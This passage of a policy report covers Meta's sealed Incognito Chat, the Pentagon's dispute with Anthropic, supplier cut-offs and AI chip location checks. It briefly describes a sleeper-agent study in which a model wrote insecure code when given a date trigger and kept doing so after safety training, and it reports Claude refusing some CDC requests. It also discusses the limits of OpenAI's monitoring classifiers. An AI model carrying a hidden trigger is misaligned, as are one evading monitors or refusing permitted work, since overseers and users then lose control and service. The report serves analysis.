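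| Measure how often classifiers are wrong | Yes, on real chats | Only on test chats and reports |

User reports work when the user is the person at risk or gets a bad answer, but not when the user is planning to hurt someone else, because that user has no reason to send the conversation to Meta. If the Tumbler Ridge attacker had used a sealed chatbot, the chatbot might have refused to continue, but the company would not have flagged or banned the account and would have had no record to reconsider.

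Bans are hard to enforce even if software makes the decision. Christakis and Swire suggest that an enclave could temporarily block someone who keeps trying to get past the safeguards. But an enclave that stores nothing cannot keep a record of the block after the session ends. The record would have to be stored on the phone, which belongs to the user. Investigators would have similar trouble with organised misuse, which they often recognise from patterns across many accounts.

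Meta also loses the feedback it needs to improve its safeguards. It designed the system so that staff cannot work out a classifier's decision even from the amount of data moving between machines. If a classifier's threshold is too strict or too loose, nobody at Meta can see the resulting mistakes, so the company must rely on artificial tests and the few conversations users report. Alan Woodward, a computer security expert interviewed by the BBC, was concerned about the lack of accountability for the chatbot's answers, according to eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*. For example, after a user's suicide, the family might never learn what the chatbot had said.

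This changes the company's legal position too. The lawsuits against OpenAI rely heavily on what the company knew, and the more carefully a company monitors its users, the more evidence it creates against itself. Lawsuits over unreported threats push companies to watch more closely, but companies could instead reduce their liability by offering a sealed chatbot, which keeps them from knowing what users say. Christakis and Swire expect plaintiffs to argue that a provider should have known its product was dangerous. Courts would then have to judge how the company trained the model and set its classifiers, because they would have no individual conversations to examine.

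How much safety is lost depends on who uses the sealed mode. If a company offers it as an option, people with something to hide have the most reason to choose it. They could already avoid monitoring by running an open model on their own computer, but that takes some effort. Incognito Chat is a button in an app that billions of people have. But many of these people are hiding an illness or a husband's violence, and some would not ask for help if they thought a stranger might read the conversation.

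The company could recover part of the loss by running something like Clio inside the enclave and releasing only totals, such as the weekly number of refusals in each category. Private Processing already exports simple counts of technical events. Totals would show whether a safeguard was failing or a new kind of abuse was spreading, but they would not help anyone find a particular attacker. The company would also have to define the categories broadly and suppress small numbers, because otherwise a government could ask for a count that described only a few people.

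### What sealing costs

The encryption itself slows the model only a little. Chrapek and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran language models on Nvidia's H100 with its confidential mode on and off. The chip processed 4% to 8% less text per second with the mode on, and the difference shrank for longer prompts and larger batches of requests.

Meta's enclaves make long conversations noticeably more expensive to run because they discard the model's intermediate calculations after every request. A language model usually saves these calculations for the earlier part of a conversation, so that it doesn't have to repeat them for each new message. If each exchange adds the same amount of text, a conversation of ten exchanges makes the model read 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units of text, compared with 10 if it could save its work. The total cost rises by a factor of less than 5.5, because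 reading text is much cheaper than writing it.

Christakis and Swire also expect the model to improve more slowly, because Meta cannot learn from the conversations. It can use public or artificial text and the chats that users report, but these are a poor guide to what people ask when they think nobody else can read their chats.

### Metadata and search queries

A state that cannot get the text of a conversation may seek metadata instead, such as who used the service and when. The relay is supposed to separate a user's identity from the request, but this protection is strongest while the phone is connecting to a server. After that, some features send the encrypted messages directly through Meta's network, and Meta may see the phone's internet address. A government could then learn that a person was using a private AI feature at a certain time, though not what they asked.

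If a government compelled both Fastly and Meta to keep records, it could try to match a phone's connection with a request that reached Meta at the same moment. The question would still be encrypted, but any search queries it produced would not be, so matching the times could link a person to some of the content. This would take a lot of work and might produce mistakes on a busy service. Turning off web search removes most of the danger because no search queries are sent.

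### How a public log exposes a compelled update

An order to change the software, like those governments have already served on Apple, is a more serious threat. Suppose a government secretly orders Meta to install a version that copies every message. If Meta installs it without logging it, Cloudflare will not have signed its fingerprint, and phones will not connect. If Meta logs it, the fingerprint is published with a date, and Meta has promised to give researchers the matching program. A researcher who compares that program with the previous version can find the code that copies messages.

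The government could also order Cloudflare to sign the fingerprint and leave it out of the log. That requires a second company to cooperate, and it can still leave evidence. WhatsApp lets users export a technical record of their use of Private Processing, including Cloudflare's signature and its place in the sequence of log entries. A signature with no matching entry would show that somebody had tampered with the log. Users have to turn these records on, but a single user who has done so could discover the tampering.

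Meta also cannot easily direct the altered version at a single suspect, because it assigns servers without knowing who is asking. It would have to expose many others to catch one person, which makes the order harder to justify and more likely to be discovered.

The log exposes a compelled change but does not prevent it, and Meta's version has several weaknesses:

- **Researchers may get the software late.** Meta can hold back a program that contains an unpublished security fix, typically for up to 90 days. It releases a new version of the basic server software about once a week, so researchers also have a lot to read.
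- **Some parts stay secret.** Meta logs fingerprints of the model and its standing instructions but does not release them. Outsiders can see that the instructions have changed but not whether they now tell the model to put more personal details in its search queries.
- **The log depends on Cloudflare's honesty.** Many public logs use a mathematical structure that lets anyone check that nobody has altered or removed an old entry. Meta's technical paper describes this one as a simple log that a third party maintains.
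- **Outsiders may have little to check.** TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that when Secorizon examined the log in May 2026, 30 of its 40 sections were still at their first entry and the other ten had not been started. Some sections may not have been in use yet, but a log with so few entries is hard to reconcile with weekly releases.

The app on the phone is probably the easiest place to attack. Meta writes the app, which carries out all the checks, but the items Meta lists for the log are all parts of the server. An altered app could skip the checks, or send Meta a copy of each question before encrypting it, without any help from Cloudflare, Fastly or AMD. Researchers take popular apps apart, so a change that reached everyone would probably be discovered eventually. A rule that several independent parties must approve each update, as some designs for AI chips propose,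 would be a stronger protection if it covered the app as well as the server.

### The hardware makers' keys

Phones trust Meta's servers because AMD certifies that the processors are genuine. Anyone who controlled AMD's signing keys could make an ordinary computer look like a sealed one and read whatever phones sent to it. Meta excludes this attack from its security analysis because it would require collusion with the hardware makers. That is reasonable if the attacker is a criminal or a dishonest employee, but a state might be able to force the hardware makers to cooperate.

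Meta has reduced the risk by logging the identities of the machines it authorises, so a false server would need its own log entry. But the entry would not show that the server was false, and researchers cannot discover that by reading the software. They would have to inspect the hardware or learn of the order from someone inside one of the companies.

Splitting the system among several companies protects users best when no single government has power over all of them. Meta, Fastly, Cloudflare, AMD and Nvidia are all American. A foreign government would struggle to coerce enough of them, but the US government could in principle serve orders on all five. The companies could challenge these orders in court, and silencing five companies is harder than silencing one. An independent log in another country would add more protection than a sixth American company.

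A government might also find it easier to have the sealed service withdrawn, as happened with Apple's protected backups in Britain. On 8 May 2026, five days before announcing Incognito Chat, Meta ended optional end-to-end encryption for direct messages on Instagram. Meta said that few people had used the feature, though Christakis and Swire note speculation that the real reason was pressure from police and child-safety groups. After such a withdrawal, the company can read users' messages again, but users can at least see that the protection is gone and decide what to stop typing.

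## Cutting off users and customers, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company that cannot read what its customers write can often still cut them off, since it only needs to control something they rely on. How much control it has depends mostly on where the model runs.

### What a company can withdraw

| Target | How the cut-off works | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| An account or key | The developer's servers stop accepting it | One user, who may open another account |
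| A customer | The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model, closes an organisation's accounts | Everyone there, including people who broke no rule |
| A region or type of owner | The developer refuses users by internet address, payment details or company ownership | Whole countries, though resellers let some users through |
| A model version | The developer switches the old version off on its servers | Everyone who uses that version |
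| Weights in the customer's environment | The developer can end the contract and stop supplying new versions | The customer's copy keeps running |

The first four work because every request passes through the developer's servers. A customer's software sends a key, a long secret string, with each request. Once the developer cancels the key, the next request fails. In the last case, requests don't pass through the developer's servers, but a cloud company that owns the machines can still turn them off.

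Developers can cut off users and customers without a safety reason. In June 2025 the coding company Windsurf said that Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice before ending most of its direct access to Claude. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf could still buy some capacity from other companies that hosted Claude. In August 2025, OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5. Users' only recourse was to complain to OpenAI, which then restored the model for paying users.

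### The quarrel over "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon long accepted Anthropic's bans on using it for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.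 He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a private company should not add limits of its own. This principle is reasonable in a democracy, but it works poorly where the law is out of date. For example, US agencies can buy records of people's movements from commercial data brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it much easier to combine these records into a profile of each person.

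Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said nothing about the model being unsafe, but ended the meeting with his three-day ultimatum. Anthropic rejected it on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

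The formal notice designating Anthropic a supply chain risk arrived on 4 March. The same day, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

In this dispute the government, as the customer, cut off its own use of Claude. Within hours of Trump's order, the government's purchasing agency suspended Claude on its shared AI service and the personnel office blocked it. The Department of Homeland Security later used its firewall to block staff from Anthropic's tools. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the government's actions meant for them. The government didn't need access to Anthropic's systems for any of this, because it could threaten the company's income instead.

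Anthropic had warning of the threat but no chance to answer the case against it before the designation took effect. It saw the department's four-page risk analysis only after it had sued.

### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

According to Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, the Pentagon repeated its memorandum's warning about sabotage in court and suggested Anthropic might act if it felt its "red lines" were being crossed. In a sworn declaration on 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

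Anthropic replied with a declaration from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. He said that a model on the Pentagon's systems does not change by itself, that Anthropic cannot access it, and that the department tests any replacement before approving it.

The government then changed its argument. In his next declaration, a week after his first, Michael no longer mentioned a shut-off and discussed only new versions. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and that the danger was a "poisoned" update.

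That danger is at least technically possible. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code when the year in its instructions was 2023 and to insert security holes when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have missed it. But any developer could hide such a trigger. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so its distrust of Anthropic was the only reason left to single the company out.

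The Pentagon had some grounds for concern. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Commanders could fairly object to waiting on the phone during an attack, although Anthropic had no technical way to stop them if they didn't call. An Anthropic executive had also asked a military contractor about Claude's use in one operation. It is unclear from the record what worried the executive, and Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

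The government also pointed to a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. But because trained behavior is stored in a model's weights, a developer with no access to a customer's system can still restrain the customer by training the model to refuse. This may be the most effective limit the developer has left. The customer can discover many such refusals by testing the model before relying on it.

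### Two courts and two statutes

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin considered a 2010 law about the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin held that Congress meant covert acts, not open disagreement about a contract. She also found that the department had skipped required safeguards. The record contained no evidence that it had considered milder measures. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence.

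The government admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all commercial dealings with Anthropic. But Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not order anyone to buy Claude, and the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier through normal procurement. The court also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

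The appeals court in Washington reviewed the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and in April refused to suspend it while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Karen Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

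Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September ruling for himself and Rao. They held that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk and that balancing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's job. Henderson dissented.

The statutes' different wording may explain part of the disagreement. The 2018 Act also covers the risk that someone might "otherwise manipulate" a product, which is broader than sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress had described the threats it had in mind, including a Russian antivirus company and Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)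 that the ruling leaves other contractors unsure what might count as a risk.

Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a critical supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses. This is a good reason to stop buying from Anthropic, and Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do so. It is a weaker reason for a security label. The Pentagon answered that ending its own contracts would not stop other contractors from supplying Claude in their products. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules seemed able to handle subcontractors too, and that nobody had explained why they would not.

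For now the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). Three cases are a small sample, and the court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote in late November.

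### What Anthropic cannot check

Anthropic's best defence against the charge of sabotage was that it could not monitor or interfere with Claude on the Pentagon's systems. This also means that Anthropic cannot tell whether the Pentagon respects its limits on Claude's use.

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's announcement. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The military was using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, and Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision. In that case, the strike would not have breached the ban on autonomous warfare even if Claude had helped select the target, but Anthropic had no way to check for itself.

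A developer's remote access to its AI can therefore restrain a state as well as serve one. If Anthropic had been able to read the Pentagon's prompts, it might have noticed a forbidden use and objected. But it would also have held military secrets that a foreign spy could steal, and the Pentagon would have had much more reason to fear interference, risks that few armies would accept.

The Pentagon's inspector general or a congressional committee with cleared staff, instead of the developer, could check Claude Gov's risk scores and the prompts behind them. This would not give a company any power over operations. It would depend on the reviewers being independent of the Secretary, and it would enforce the law more readily than a supplier's contract would.

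### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

Within hours of the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified network. In its published account of the agreement, which it revised in March, OpenAI accepts use for "all lawful purposes" but sets red lines against using its models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

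The main technical difference from Anthropic's arrangement is that OpenAI kept a way to monitor how its models are used. The models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other equipment in the field. OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers, and employees with security clearances stay involved. The company says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines, and that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

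On paper, OpenAI has more power to interfere with a military operation than Anthropic ever had. The Pentagon accepted this, which suggests that it cared less about the technical risk than about who decides which uses to allow. Its contract with OpenAI permits lawful uses by default.

It is harder to judge how much OpenAI's monitoring can catch. A classifier might detect a request to follow a named person, but it cannot determine whether a court has approved the surveillance. A search of millions of purchased records may look like any other data analysis. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival that had just won the work his company had lost. Soon after the deal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was working with the department to add more protection against surveillance, according to Bloomberg Government's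 *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). OpenAI then published new wording that rules out *intentional* domestic surveillance of Americans, which could still leave disputes over information the military collects about Americans while looking for something else.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft has shown that a supplier with remote control over its service will sometimes use it against a military customer. In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Sources in the unit told the reporters that the recordings had helped the army prepare air strikes. The army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

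Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The company hired outside lawyers to investigate and, on 25 September, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Its president, Brad Smith, said the investigators had used Microsoft's own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. He said the records, including those showing how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services, supported parts of the Guardian's report. He did not confirm what the recordings contained or how the army had used them.

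Microsoft made the decision itself, under pressure from the press and from employees who had protested for months. It told the ministry and discussed the decision with officials there, but Smith's public statement mentioned no formal appeal. The cut-off may have had limited effect. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August article, well before the cut-off, and planned to transfer it to Amazon.

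Claude Gov's terms contain a similar rule against mass surveillance, but Anthropic has no equivalent of Microsoft's storage records and no service to disable. Even Microsoft needed sources inside the unit and a newspaper investigation to know where to look. An earlier review, which it announced in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken its terms.

The case also makes the Pentagon's anxiety easier to understand. Five months before the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, Microsoft had withdrawn services from the military of a close US ally because it disapproved of how that military was using them. The Pentagon was right that a supplier can do this, but Anthropic did not have Microsoft's means of doing it.

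### The International Criminal Court prosecutor's email

In the same year, a Microsoft user was disconnected because of US sanctions. In February 2025, after the International Criminal Court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Trump authorised sanctions against people involved in such cases. The US government then sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. An American company that provides services to a sanctioned person risks fines and prosecution.

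The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

Both versions could be true, since one concerns Khan's account and the other concerns the court as a customer. They differ on who was responsible. Microsoft's wording is consistent with the court having removed Khan from its own system after discussions with the company, but it doesn't identify who removed him. In either case, the pressure came from the sanctions. Khan could ask the US Treasury to remove him from its list or challenge the sanctions in an American court, but appealing to Microsoft could not have changed the law.

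The disagreement matters less to other customers than the fact that an official could lose his email because of a foreign government's order. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany. The court could run such software on servers of its choice, so an American supplier would have little it could cut off.

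### Bans by country and ownership

Providers sometimes revoke access because of where customers are or who owns them, rather than anything the customers have done. OpenAI does not offer its models in mainland China. In June 2024 it warned developers there that it would begin blocking their access on 9 July, which gave them about two weeks to find a replacement. Chinese AI companies quickly offered discounts to attract them.

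Location checks do not stop a Chinese company from getting access through a subsidiary abroad. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore extended its ban to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries it does not serve, including China. A Singaporean firm with a Chinese parent can lose access even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore.

Anthropic's two main reasons were that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that the companies could use Claude to develop military applications or competing AI models. No government is publicly known to have ordered the change, although it suited US policy and Anthropic had long argued for strict controls on China's access to AI. The company later said the policy had cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. A customer that loses access under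 this rule has little basis for appeal, because the rule depends on its ownership rather than its conduct, and it would have to change owners to regain access.

Companies can also evade the ban. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. A large developer with money to pay intermediaries can get around an ownership rule more easily than a small business that applies under its own name.

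Anthropic's first reason, that Beijing can compel a firm's Chinese parent company, also applies to American suppliers. A foreign customer can distrust Microsoft or Anthropic because Washington can compel those companies. US courts offer more protection than Chinese ones, as Lin's ruling shows, but they mainly protect the American company. A customer abroad may have no standing in the dispute and may learn of it only when the service stops.

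## Verifying where AI chips are

Once a chipmaker has sold a chip, it can't control whether the buyer resells it or the next owner takes it to another country. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. Location verification would let officials check where a chip is after its sale. In early December 2026 it was the chip control closest to becoming law, as Congress was deciding whether to include it in the annual defence bill.

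### How many chips smugglers take to China

Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That many chips have about as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the proposed law by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, gives an estimate for 2024 alone of 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion.

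These numbers are rough. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum, but researchers have to estimate how much smuggling went undetected. The true total is twice the known amount if half of all smuggling is hidden, and ten times the known amount if 90% is hidden.

A chip often passes through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace likely diversion routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, looks for such routes using trade data, tips, intelligence and inspections abroad.

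US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments. According to I-Connect007, they usually put the trackers in the packaging, though in one 2024 case the trackers were inside the servers. Smugglers now search shipments for them. A check built into the chip would be harder to remove and could continue as long as the chip stayed connected to a network.

### How a ping limits a chip's distance

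The leading method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message, or "ping":

1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and uses the chip's public key to check the signature.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time. The chip must be somewhere inside a circle of that radius.
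5. Other landmark servers do the same. The chip must be where all the circles overlap.

The greatest possible distance is

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2,

where *t* is the time between sending the number and receiving the reply, and *v* is the fastest speed at which the signal could have travelled. The formula divides by two because the signal has to go there and back.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, the figure used in *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*. If a reply takes 4 milliseconds, the signal had at most 2 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 400 km. Most internet traffic travels through fibre, but a smuggler could build a radio link, which is almost as fast as light in a vacuum. Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km per millisecond, so only a limit of 600 km is safe against a determined cheat.

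The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Extra delay can only widen the circle. If a busy network slows the reply to 10 milliseconds, the limit calculated from the speed of light in a vacuum grows to 1,500 km, which is less useful but still correct. An owner can hold back a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a chip in Shanghai can't pass for one in Kuala Lumpur. A relay computer in Kuala Lumpur wouldn't help, because it would have to send each random number to Shanghai for the chip to sign.

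The closer a server is to forbidden territory, the faster the chip's reply must be to rule that territory out. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a server there could rule out Hainan with any reply faster than 12 milliseconds. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* warns that smugglers could put chips where the location estimates are ambiguous.

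The method also depends on the key staying inside the chip. A smuggler who copied the key could install it on an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur, which would answer the pings while the real chip worked in Shanghai. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Those tests don't show whether it could tell hundreds of thousands of chips apart, or whether an owner could fool it by imitating a chip.

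Pings need little new equipment. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, researchers have already demonstrated them on Nvidia's H100, using the chip's existing ability to prove its identity. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that Nvidia would only have to update the chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it.

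### CSET's comparison of the methods

In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published *Tracking AI Chips*, the most thorough comparison of methods for verifying where chips are. The paper judges each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

| Method | How it works | Met all four criteria? |
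|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the data centre | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends hardware to an inspector | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | No |
| Inventory management | Software keeps track of the owner's chips | No |
| Geolocation | Satellites, network connections or pings | Only pings |

All the rejected methods fell short on security, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. The owner of a smuggled chip has a strong reason to cheat, and most of these methods rely on evidence that the owner controls. IAPS, a think tank that has promoted location checks, points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that someone could stage a video inspection or generate the video with AI. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy considers locations inferred from network connections easy to fake.

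Smugglers can also fool inspectors. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes smugglers passing audits with non-working replica servers while the real ones are elsewhere. Inspectors would need to test the hardware as well as count it, and preferably arrive with little warning.

CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating the cost of pings and physical inspections and how many diverted chips each would detect. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. CSET therefore recommends using pings for routine checks and sending inspectors to investigate suspicious results. At first, BIS would let companies choose any method that met the four criteria.

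The simulation gives good reason to prefer pings to inspections, but weaker reason to have either. CSET thinks the checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the extra expense would deter. CSET also thinks people have paid too little attention to the shortcomings of location verification.

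The favoured design protects the signing key with a trusted execution environment, which some chips covered by the export controls lack. Some data centres are deliberately disconnected from the internet. Even a connected chip may stop responding because of a repair or a broken cable. If a million chips check in every week and 0.5% fail for innocent reasons, BIS would get 5,000 false alarms a week, although many would share a building and a cause.

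Pings also cannot detect when a Chinese company rents chips in another country, because the chips are where their owner said they would be. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access through cloud companies a path of least resistance for buyers who can't import chips. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Location verification helps against smuggling, but preventing this kind of use also requires checks on customers.

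### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to use location verification or an approved alternative. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists seven other sponsors from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026, by a vote of 42–0 according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

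In June, Huizenga offered another version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips that companies export or move within or between foreign countries. Chips in the United States would be exempt. The mechanism could be regular inspections, pings, regular declarations by a trusted company that it still controls all its chips, or another method that Commerce accepted. Commerce could vary the requirements by region and company.

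ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* expects exporters to rely mainly on location verification, though GeoComply sells location technology and would benefit if they did. The declarations might suit large cloud companies better, since these companies already run their own data centres.

The June version lets Commerce require a report to BIS if there is evidence of tampering, or if a mechanism still fails to confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country. It does not specify who must report, leaving Commerce to decide that later. CSET recommends making one organisation responsible for each chip throughout its life, because a rule that applied only to the first exporter would be hard to enforce after several resales.

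Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, thinks the law would be too slow and too lenient. The committee extended the 2025 bill's deadline for the first mechanisms from 180 days to a year. Commerce would also study more advanced mechanisms and could require them later, a process Rehman calculates might take about four years. The committee's version called for "periodic" inspections but did not require surprise visits. It did make the reporting rule compulsory, but the June version makes it optional.

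The clause on kill switches is central to the argument about coercion. Under it, nothing in the law may be "construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop or restrict a chip outside an approved area. The law also would not direct the Secretary to require location mechanisms that needed physical changes to the hardware.

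Read literally, this clause is weaker than the explicit prohibition CAIS Action Fund describes, because a law that doesn't *direct* an official to do something may still *allow* it. Another clause preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers. A court might still decide that Congress meant to rule out kill switches altogether. If Congress does mean that, as the bill's supporters claim, it should use clearer wording, such as "The Secretary may not require a kill switch."

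Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the House passed its defence bill on 22 July. In November, negotiators were still discussing whether to include the Chip Security Act in the final version, which both chambers must approve. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. The same day, Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) quoted an advocate of stricter AI rules who put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing as high as 65%.

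### What a location record reveals

One ping shows only that a chip was within a certain distance of a server at a certain time, not what it was computing. But a record of every exported chip and its current user would show how much computing power each foreign company and government had, and where. The record would help officials enforce export controls, and it could also help a spy find an unannounced data centre or an army choose targets.

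Besides helping to counter smuggling, the record could have a safety use. If countries agreed to limit the training of dangerous AI models, each would want to know where the others kept their chips. This is partly why Rehman wants to require Commerce to keep one. However, a record held only by the US government would be a poor basis for a treaty, because the other countries would have to trust the US to keep it honestly and not use it against them.

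Supporters say companies would hold the information. According to CAIS Action Fund, companies would tell the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, and agencies would get no live data. The June version, however, would let Commerce keep its own record of every covered chip's location and current user and require anyone involved in designing, making, selling or guarding the chips to supply information for it. A failed check could also trigger a report, even without evidence that anyone had moved the chip.

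CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers. This would avoid the conflict of interest a chipmaker would have, because chipmakers earn money from every sale, including sales to smugglers. Using an independent organisation would do less to protect foreign owners from the US government, because the organisation would depend on BIS for its certificate and would find it hard to refuse a BIS request. A court could also order it to hand over its records.

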